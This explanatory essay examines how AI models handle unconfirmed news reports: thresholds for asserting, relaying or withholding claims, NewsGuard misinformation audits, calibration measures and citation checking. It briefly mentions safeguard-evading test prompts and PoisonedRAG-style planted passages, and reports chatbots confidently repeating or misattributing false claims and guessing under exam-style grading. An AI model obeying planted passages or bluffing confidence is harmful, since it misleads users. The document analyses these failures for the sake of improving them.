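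With *A* for the cost of a false assertion, *R* for relaying a falsehood, *W* for withholding a truth and *r* for relaying a truth, the general rule is:

withhold below R / (R + W − r)

assert above (A − R) / (A − R + r)

Relaying can be the best choice only if the first threshold is lower than the second, which depends on users noticing who made the claim. If they ignored attributions and treated relayed claims almost like assertions, the penalty for relaying a falsehood might be 7. The thresholds would then be 91% and 87%, so relaying would never be the best choice, and the model should switch from withholding to asserting at 90%.

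The calculation has so far left out denial, which is never better than withholding under these costs because withholding a falsehood costs nothing. That zero cost is unrealistic when the user believes a false rumour and would benefit from a correction. If leaving the user uncorrected costs 0.5 and denying a truth costs 9, the model should deny the claim when the probability that it is true is below about 6%, and withhold when the probability is between 6% and 68%.

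All these thresholds apply only if the model is well calibrated. Suppose a model asserts every claim it considers 97% likely to be true, but only 85% of them are true. Its average penalty is 9 × 0.15, or 1.35. Relaying the same claims would have reduced that to 0.56. An overconfident model therefore loses most of the benefit of relaying, and needs to correct its estimates before using the thresholds.

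The ranking of these outcomes is fairly uncontroversial. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, put a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It is much harder to agree on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, and this should vary with the subject.

### A criminal accusation and an evacuation order

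Suppose a local website names a shop assistant, Pavel Orin, as a thief. If the accusation is false, Orin could lose a job, and the accusation would still appear in later searches for the name. A false assertion might therefore carry a penalty of 100 and relaying a falsehood a penalty of 20, while the other penalties stay the same. With an evacuation order, a person who does not hear of it may die, so withholding a real order might carry a penalty of 50. Relaying one too hesitantly might carry a penalty of 5, since some people would wait for confirmation.

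| Claim | False assertion | Falsehood relayed | Truth withheld | Truth relayed | Withhold below | Assert above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minister's resignation | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 74% | 96% |
| A crime by a named private person | 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.3 | 97% | 99.6% |
| An evacuation order | 9 | 2 | 50 | 5 | 4% | 58% |

The model should withhold the accusation against Orin unless the evidence is exceptionally good, but it can often state something narrower. If the police publish a notice that they have charged Orin with theft, the charge may be almost certain while Orin's guilt is much less certain, so the model can assert only the charge. If the user only wants to know about thefts in the area, the model can also leave out Orin's name, which removes most of the possible harm.

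The public has a stronger interest in accusations against people with power. If the accused were Varga, the harm from withholding a true report of bribery might be 5. The threshold for relaying it would then fall from 97% to 81%, while the threshold for asserting it would stay at 99.6%. The model could tell users about a well-supported investigation long before it could state that Varga was guilty.

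A model should relay the village radio station's report of a burst dam to someone who lives below the dam. The probability that the dam has burst is 33% using an accurate estimate of the station's reliability and 5% using an unfairly low one, and both are above the 4% threshold for evacuation.

The upper threshold of 58% is harder to accept. A model that used it would assert that a dam had burst when it might be wrong two times in five, which breaks both Williamson's rule and Lackey's. A better solution is to make the relayed warning more effective, for example by writing, "The village radio station reports that the dam has burst. I can't confirm this, but if you live below it, move to high ground now." If that reduced the loss from relaying a true report from 5 to 0.5, the threshold for assertion would rise to 93%. The user could then act on a 33% chance of a flood without the model claiming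 that the flood has happened.

False alarms also do harm, because people who leave home for nothing may ignore the next warning. If that raised the harm of relaying a false warning to 10, the lower threshold would be about 17%. The model would still relay the report at 33% but not at 5%, so underestimating a small local station's reliability could then have serious consequences.

### When chatbots stopped declining to answer

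In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots repeated false claims more often as developers moved them away from withholding. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots gave no answer to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to pages with false information.

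NewsGuard takes false claims from its own database and tests each chatbot with three prompts per claim, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. With ten claims, each chatbot receives 30 prompts, so one answer changes its score by 3.3 percentage points. Gemini's rise from 7% to 17%, for example, was a change from two answers to five.

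NewsGuard (2025) also calculates a broader fail rate that counts non-answers as failures, and this fell from 49% to 35%. Chatbots therefore debunked 65% of the false claims in 2025, up from 51%. Between the two audits, non-answers fell by 31 percentage points, while repeated falsehoods rose by 17 points and debunks by 14. The change was an improvement on these claims only if a non-answer was more than 55% as harmful as a repeated falsehood (17 divided by 31). Under the harm values used for Varga, a non-answer was far less harmful than that, so the chatbots got worse.

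But the audit cannot measure the main benefit of answering, because it tests only false claims. A chatbot that denied every surprising report would get a perfect score, even though it would also have denied the capture of Maduro. Chatbots that decline less often presumably answer more ordinary news questions correctly, but the results would not show this.

The comparison between the two August audits is also less stable than it looks. NewsGuard uses new claims for each audit, and the results changed a great deal within one summer. The June figures come from NewsGuard (2025) and the July figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Both audits covered 11 chatbots.

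| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If NewsGuard had published its anniversary comparison a month earlier, it would have shown the rate of repeated falsehoods rising only from 18% to 20%. The decline in non-answers is much clearer because it continued from one audit to the next.

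Web search may not fully explain the rise in repeated falsehoods either. Perplexity was already a search service in 2024, yet its rate rose from zero to 47%. NewsGuard's report does not explain this rise, according to Euronews (2025). Claude also stopped declining to answer, but its rate stayed at 10%, so a model could stop declining without repeating more falsehoods.

Some observers object that two of the three prompt styles are designed to provoke errors. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends them as realistic, because some users want support for what they already believe and others want to produce propaganda. This is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to combine all three styles in one percentage. A chatbot that refuses to write a propaganda article has arguably made the right choice, yet the broader fail rate counts refusals as failures. NewsGuard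 also accepts that repeating an audit later may give different results, because corrections appear and companies update their systems.

The three categories do not count relayed claims separately. An earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian disinformation had a similar category, for answers that repeated a false claim with a disclaimer. Only 29 of 570 answers, about 5%, did so, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Another 152 repeated the claim without one, 144 were refusals and 245 were debunks.

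The 2026 audits do not show a return to the rate of August 2024. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. That rate was lower than in August 2025 but within the range of that summer's results, and the version of ChatGPT tested, 5.2, is now well out of date. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a more favourable test from August, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines.

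### Rules that developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, harm minimisation, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Together, these two values support weighing both the evidence and the harm an error could cause.

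In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so do not show what a model should do in difficult cases. Many cases involving unconfirmed news are difficult because a model may have good reasons both to relay a report and to withhold it.

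OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can change only with an explicit instruction. A user's obvious hope that Varga has resigned should therefore not affect the answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". ChatGPT treated an unsupported premise as a false one when it denied Maduro's capture.

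Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to express calibrated confidence. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to fiction or role-play. It also prohibits creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing, which rules out misleading relays. For example, "A website reports that Orin is a thief" could be literally true and still break the rule if Claude left out that the website had no evidence.

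For disputed political questions, the constitution calls for balanced information and neutral wording, but not for false balance where the evidence is clear. OpenAI's rules are similar. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 Model Spec prohibited models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives, and treated refusing to engage with a controversial topic as a possible form of steering.

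Neither company therefore treats a refusal as automatically safe. Anthropic's constitution describes unhelpful answers as having real drawbacks. It allows Claude to decline openly but discourages deliberate vagueness. Claude can say "I can't confirm whether Varga has resigned", but it should not avoid the question with a paragraph about the difficulties of political reporting.

The documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Spec. The companies also have their own interests, and one goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A person whom a model falsely accuses can sue, as Walters and Starbuck did, but users usually don't know when a model has withheld a true report. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore give too little weight to the harm of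 withholding true reports, and its model would withhold more often than its users would want.

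## Stating how certain an answer is

Thresholds for asserting, relaying and withholding are useful only if the model's estimates are well calibrated. Even a good estimate is of little use if the wording makes the user think the model is more or less certain than it is.

### How to measure calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group many statements by their stated confidence and count the true ones in each group. This reliability table shows the result, using invented figures for 100 statements.

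| Stated confidence | Statements | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115

The Brier score grades each statement separately. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model marks ten statements 90%, and six of them are true. Its average score is

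(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

If it had marked them all 60%, the score would have been

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

No other single number would have done better than 60%. If a share *q* of the statements is true and the model marks them all *c*, the average score is

(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.09 when the model states 90% and zero when it states 60%. The second term is 0.24 in both cases because the model gave the true and false statements the same probability.

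A model can reduce the second term only by telling true statements from false ones. If it had marked the six true statements 90% and the four false ones 10%, its Brier score would have been 0.01. Its ECE would have been 0.10, because everything in the 90% group was true and nothing in the 10% group was. By ECE alone, this useful model looks worse than one that marks everything 60%. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

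Small samples can reveal severe overconfidence. If the statements a model made with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, it would get six or fewer out of ten right only about 1.3% of the time. But this assumes the errors are independent. Ten statements based on the story about Chinese cargo flights to Iran would all be wrong if the story were false, so they would count as roughly one test.

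### Why models overstate their confidence

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce good calibration. Probabilities that are consistently too high or too low make the model's predictions worse, so training tends to correct them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. In those plots, GPT-4 was well calibrated after the first stage but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers.

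Calibration does not prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model of this kind must make errors about arbitrary facts that it has rarely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many local news events also appear only once, and a model has no pattern from which to work out their details.

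A model could still answer "I don't know" to such questions. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that developers discourage this by testing models like students in an exam. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of 100 questions. If one version always guesses, it will earn about 10 points and make about 90 false statements, while a version that always declines will earn nothing. A developer that chooses the version with the higher score will pick the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading.

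Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to put the rule in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, at 75% it is 3, and at 90% it is 9. The 9-point penalty matches the harms assumed for Ana Varga's resignation, where asserting a falsehood was nine times as bad as withholding a truth.

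Users who ask about the news don't usually state a confidence threshold, so the developer has to choose one. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match every penalty to the real harm of an error, and would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. That is reasonable for an exam but less so for news, where the harm of an error varies widely.

The exam argument shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much those scores influence training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that training a model to reason with right-or-wrong rewards often worsens its calibration. Accuracy and calibration both improved when the model also had to state its confidence and the reward included a Brier score for that confidence.

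*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the penalty rule. Multiplying that rule by 1 − *t* gives 1 − *t* points for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one. Suppose the model states a confidence *c*, and software submits its answer only where the threshold is below *c*. Adding up the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and doubling the total, gives

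right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

This reward is one point for being right, minus the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states confidence *c*, the average reward is 2*pc* − *c*². This is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). They test recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, not news, so the benchmark cannot show how often a model with search guesses about this morning's events.

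Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

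A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as correct on 79% of questions, with a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. Fable 5.2 was therefore wrong on about 12% of questions, which is 57% of those it did not get right but 13% of those it answered.

The net score subtracts one point for each error, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The last column of the table subtracts 9 points instead, which raises that threshold to 90%. Some of the other figures are also calculated from the published ones.

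| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 29 |

With the larger penalty, the last-place model moves to first. The comparison is a little unfair to the two Claude models, which might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had included a penalty of 9. Still, it shows that the most knowledgeable model is not necessarily the best for questions where an error does serious harm.

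The range from 4% to 59% also suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The test is now one of nine in Artificial Analysis's main index, so at least one prominent ranking penalises wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues wanted.

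Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post put GPT-6 Astra's rate at 4.2% and, a few hours later, at 2%. Artificial Analysis found a rate of about 50% for the same model because it calculates the rate only over questions the model fails to answer correctly.

### Ways to get a confidence estimate from a model

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the result depends on the wording and format of the request. Models also tend to give high, round numbers. Jhang, whose hearsay experiment also compared ways of asking, cites earlier work in which most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%.

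Jhang asked models for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. This reduced the share of answers at the extremes in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations it also made the models respond less to new evidence, so an average that looks more cautious is not necessarily better.

A second method is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence. If the model names the same minister in eight of ten runs, the confidence is 80%. This catches answers that the model makes up afresh each time. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Repetition takes more computation, especially if each run involves a long series of searches, and it does not catch an error that the model makes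 every time.

Developers can also read the probabilities that a model assigns to its next piece of text. One method, called P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability that the next word is "True". Another has the model begin a confidence score with "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines these into one score by averaging the midpoints of the digits' ranges, weighted by probability. If the model assigns 70% to 9 and 30% to 6, its confidence is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65, or 86%.

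These internal probabilities contain more detail than a single stated number, but many companies do not let outsiders read them, and the training that turns a model into an assistant can make them less accurate. They are also hard to use for long answers. *BrowseConf* (2025), a study of web-search agents, prefers stated confidence because uncertainty about the next word differs from uncertainty about whether the whole task was done correctly.

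No method is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three on 50 difficult science questions with GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. Agreement among answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31), followed by stated confidence (0.21) and P(True) (0.19). But stated confidence was the best guide to which questions the model should leave unanswered. With only 50 questions, these differences could all be due to chance. On competition mathematics, the model got almost everything wrong, yet its stated confidence averaged 92% in the few cases where it gave a usable number.

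Training can improve these estimates. In the *Pitfalls* study, it reduced the ECE of an estimate based on repeated answers from about 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in training, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds. News questions are likely to resemble the second group, because new events keep raising questions unlike those used in training.

### Confidence in answers based on retrieved pages

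Retrieval does not solve the problem, at least in small models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models questions with three Wikipedia passages each and asked for an answer and a confidence. Averaged over four sets of questions, the ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. The average AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.68, so the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

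To find out why, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models one passage that supported the right answer, then added two unhelpful passages. When the added passages contradicted the correct one, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, but their ECE rose by roughly a third. When the added passages were irrelevant, or were on the same topic but didn't answer the question, the models' confidence rose. A model like this could become more confident about Varga's resignation after reading two articles about railway timetables.

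Liu and colleagues then trained models to judge whether each passage was useful before answering, which improved calibration. One rule behind this training is that a model should fall back on its own knowledge when passages conflict, since it cannot reliably tell which is correct. That may work for Wikipedia trivia but is a bad rule for recent events. A model following it that read a true report of Maduro's capture and an outdated page calling him president would rely on its old training text and deny the capture. The model should instead lower its confidence and compare the pages' dates and sources.

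The experiment used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so the size of the error may be different in those systems. *NOVA* also tested only stated confidence. The other two methods have a related weakness with news, whatever the model's size. If a model reads the *Courier*'s story ten times, it may answer "Yes, Varga has resigned" ten times and give the word "Yes" a probability of 99%. Both figures mainly show that the model understood the article. The probability that the article is true was only 67%, based on the *Courier*'s record and the odds of a resignation. The five runs that agreed on a Twitter rumour in Hu and colleagues' tests had the same problem.

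A system that answers news questions therefore needs to estimate how likely the retrieved reports are to be true, as well as how clearly they support the answer.

### What readers infer from the wording

Users normally see sentences instead of probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested what people infer from those sentences. They showed 301 Americans questions with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

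People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. People were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were, which means those probabilities contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

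In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and opened each one with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Participants were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants overestimated the answers' accuracy less and were better at telling which ones were right.

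The models are old, and the researchers chose questions with a wide range of model confidence, so the answers were right only 50–63% of the time. People may overestimate a more accurate model by less. But the effect of length should still worry anyone who designs news answers, because a model can easily write five fluent paragraphs about a report based on one anonymous post.

Words such as "likely" are easy to read but vague. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines "likely" as 60–70%, "highly likely" as 80–90% and "almost certain" as above 90%. On that scale, Varga's resignation was "likely" after the *Courier*'s story. A user who has not seen the scale may interpret "likely" quite differently.

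A number avoids this problem but can suggest a precision that the evidence lacks. The 67% for Varga is based on the assumption that the *Courier* had a 5% chance of running a false story. If that chance were 10%, the probability would be 50%. A model could write "probably", or "about two in three" if the user wants a figure, but it should also state the evidence so that readers can assess it for themselves, as in "Two unnamed officials told the *Courier*, and the ministry has not commented".

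### A caution in the sixth paragraph

Meta AI hedged in the wrong place in an answer that NPR collected in July 2026 for its test of chatbots and foreign propaganda. The question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI first attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, then described what had "been reported".

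*Le Point* never ran such a story. The claim came from a video imitating the magazine that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread. Meta AI wrote in the sixth paragraph of its answer, under the heading "Context & caveats", that it could not find official French or Ukrainian confirmation, and repeated this at the end.

Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none, but doubted that it helps much if readers must first scroll through several repetitions of the false claim. Findings by Steyvers and colleagues support this, since the earlier paragraphs could raise readers' confidence before they reached the warning in the sixth. Some readers would stop before then.

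The important fact was that *Le Point* had not published the story, and a model could have looked for the article before crediting it. Moving the caution to the top would not have been enough, because a reader who learns that two governments have not confirmed the story will still think that a well-known magazine investigated it. Meta AI's phrase "in public reporting yet" even suggests that confirmation may follow.

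A better answer, with an invented search date, might read:

> There is no good evidence that more than 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. A video made to look like a *Le Point* report makes this claim, but *Le Point* published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media have spread the video. I found no official figures on how many soldiers, if any, overstayed. I last searched on 15 July 2026.

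The first sentence answers the question, so a user who stops there still gets the right impression. The answer then gives the claim and its real origin together, and states as fact only what the model can confirm. It does not deny that any soldier overstayed, because a fake video is not evidence either way. The date lets a later reader see that newer information may exist.

This version requires a fact-check or a statement from *Le Point*. If the model has only searched for the article and found nothing, it should write "I can't find this report on *Le Point*'s website". This claim is weaker, because the search may have missed a page, but the reader still learns that the attribution is doubtful.

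### Whether hedging tells readers anything

A common and correct objection to such care is that hedging every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and adds "this may be inaccurate" to all of them. The warning is equally likely on right and wrong answers, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the chance that any given answer is right stays at 80%.

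Now suppose the model adds the warning to 16 of the 20 wrong answers and only 8 of the 80 right ones. Two-thirds of the 24 answers with a warning are wrong, and 72 of the 76 without one, or about 95%, are right. The warnings make the plain answers more useful, because readers can rely on those and check the rest.

The model should also hedge only the part of an answer that is in doubt. If the ministry has announced that Varga resigned, but the reason comes from an unnamed official, the model should state the resignation plainly and attribute the reason to the official. A general warning at the end would make readers doubt the announcement without telling them that only the reason is uncertain. When the evidence is too poor even for a hedged claim, the model should withhold the claim.

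The objection is hardest to answer for models whose confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. A model with an AUROC of 0.55, like some of those in *NOVA*, would hedge almost at random, and rewording the hedges would not help. But it can still describe its evidence. A user who knows that the only source is an anonymous post can discount the claim, even if the model's estimate of its probability is badly wrong.

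## Recording where a claim came from and correcting it later

A model can explain that the report of Ana Varga's resignation comes from two unnamed officials only if that information is still attached to the claim when it writes the answer. If the *Courier* later withdraws its story, the company that runs the model needs the same information to find the answers that relied on it. The provenance of a claim, image or document is the history of where it came from and what people or software did to it on the way.

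### What to record for each claim

One answer about Varga may contain a dozen claims from different sources, so each claim needs its own record. The table shows a record for the claim about the resignation, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ana Varga has resigned as transport minister |
| Original speakers | Two ministry officials, unnamed |
| Intermediate outlets | The *Courier*, then a radio station's website |
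| Published | Tuesday, 10:00 (*Courier*) and 10:45 (radio station) |
| Retrieved | Tuesday, 11:20 |
| Supporting passage | "Two ministry officials said on Tuesday that Ms Varga had resigned." |
| Later corrections | None found at 11:20 |

The publication time shows how old the news is, and the retrieval time shows how long the outlet has had to change the story since the model retrieved it. The record should include the text of the passage as well as a link, because the page may change. For example, someone who saved only a link to NPR's story about Justice Alito's retirement would probably now find the editor's note withdrawing it.

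If the *Courier* retracts its story, the software should mark the claim as withdrawn but keep the record. Without the record, the model might find the radio station's copy a week later and treat the claim as new.

### From a web page to a citation

A claim can lose most of this information before it appears in an answer, even if nobody makes anything up. Suppose the *Courier* publishes its story at 10:00 and softens it at 10:40, after one of the officials calls back.

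| Step | What the system has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Web page, 10:00 | "Two ministry officials said on Tuesday that Ms Varga had resigned over the rail contracts." | Nothing yet |
| Search index, 10:05 | A copy of that page | The change at 10:40 to "had offered to resign" |
| Excerpt, 11:20 | "Ms Varga had resigned over the rail contracts" | The officials and the day |
| Model's summary | "Varga resigned over the rail contracts." | Any sign that this is someone's account |
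| Citation | A link to a copy on a news portal | The *Courier*'s name and its later version |

A model can repair most of the damage by opening the *Courier*'s own page before it answers. This is not always possible, because a publisher can ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit its site. The search index may then contain only copies from other sites. For example, ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler.

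That example comes from Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools that the Tow Center published in March 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original article in the first three results.

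The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Business agreements between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee a correct link. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although the *Tribune* was a Perplexity partner.

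The researchers ran each query once, and all eight tools have changed a great deal since. Identifying an article from an excerpt is also harder than citing a page the tool has just opened, because the tool already has that page's address. Broken links now seem to be a minor problem for leading models. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 94% of the links worked in research reports by 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The bigger problem was that the linked pages often did not support the claims.

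### How software attaches and checks citations

A model can add citations as it writes, or software can add them to a finished answer. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a system of each kind. LongCite attaches citations to individual sentences, while RARR researches an existing answer, revises it and adds sources. A citation added afterwards may not show where the claim came from, because the software might find a page that agrees with the claim but that the model never read.

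A stricter method ties each claim to a passage copied word for word. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, checks whether every claim has a quotation, whether the quotation matches the source, and whether it establishes the whole claim. Invented quotations are easy to catch because ordinary software can compare a quotation with the source character by character, but deciding whether a quotation is sufficient requires judgement.

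Researchers usually define sufficiency as entailment. A passage entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the passage is. According to *AtomCite* (2026), a framework called AIS first set out how people should judge whether a source supports an answer, and later work automated the judgement. A typical automatic check now works like this:

1. **Split the answer into single facts.** "Varga resigned on Tuesday over the rail contracts" contains three: Varga resigned, it happened on Tuesday, and the contracts were the reason.
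2. **Fetch the cited pages** and ask a model whether, taken together, they entail each fact.
3. **Test each citation separately.** *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) includes this step to catch irrelevant citations, since a model could otherwise pass by citing everything it found.
4. **Repair or remove what fails.** In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), software ranks the other passages the model received, proposes the best match, and checks that passage before changing the citation.

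The second step has to be strict, as the *Courier*'s passage shows. The passage entails that two officials said Varga had resigned, but not that she had. A lenient checker would probably accept "Varga resigned" anyway and miss the most important loss in the chain, the attribution to the officials.

Even a strict check tests only whether the page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which a few planted passages changed a system's answers about 90% of the time. A model that accurately quoted such a passage would pass every step above.

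Onweller and colleagues checked the citations in reports that 14 models wrote on 130 research questions. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. Among the 11 models from the three big companies, more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the share of supported claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

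A smaller share of the models' claims was supported when they searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts from different pages.

Their method may have made the scores too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any it wasn't meant to support. This would explain the decline only if such mismatches became much more common as the models searched more. For a question about one resignation, a few pages close to the original source are probably better than dozens of others.

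### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) applied a similar check to the AI answers that most people see. The researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending American searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of these produced an overview. Software split the overviews into single claims and compared 98,020 of those claims with the text of all the pages cited in the same overview.

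| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page contains the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels cover 11.0% of the claims. Some of these claims may be true. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on the site AXS, which none of its cited pages mentioned. Another stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

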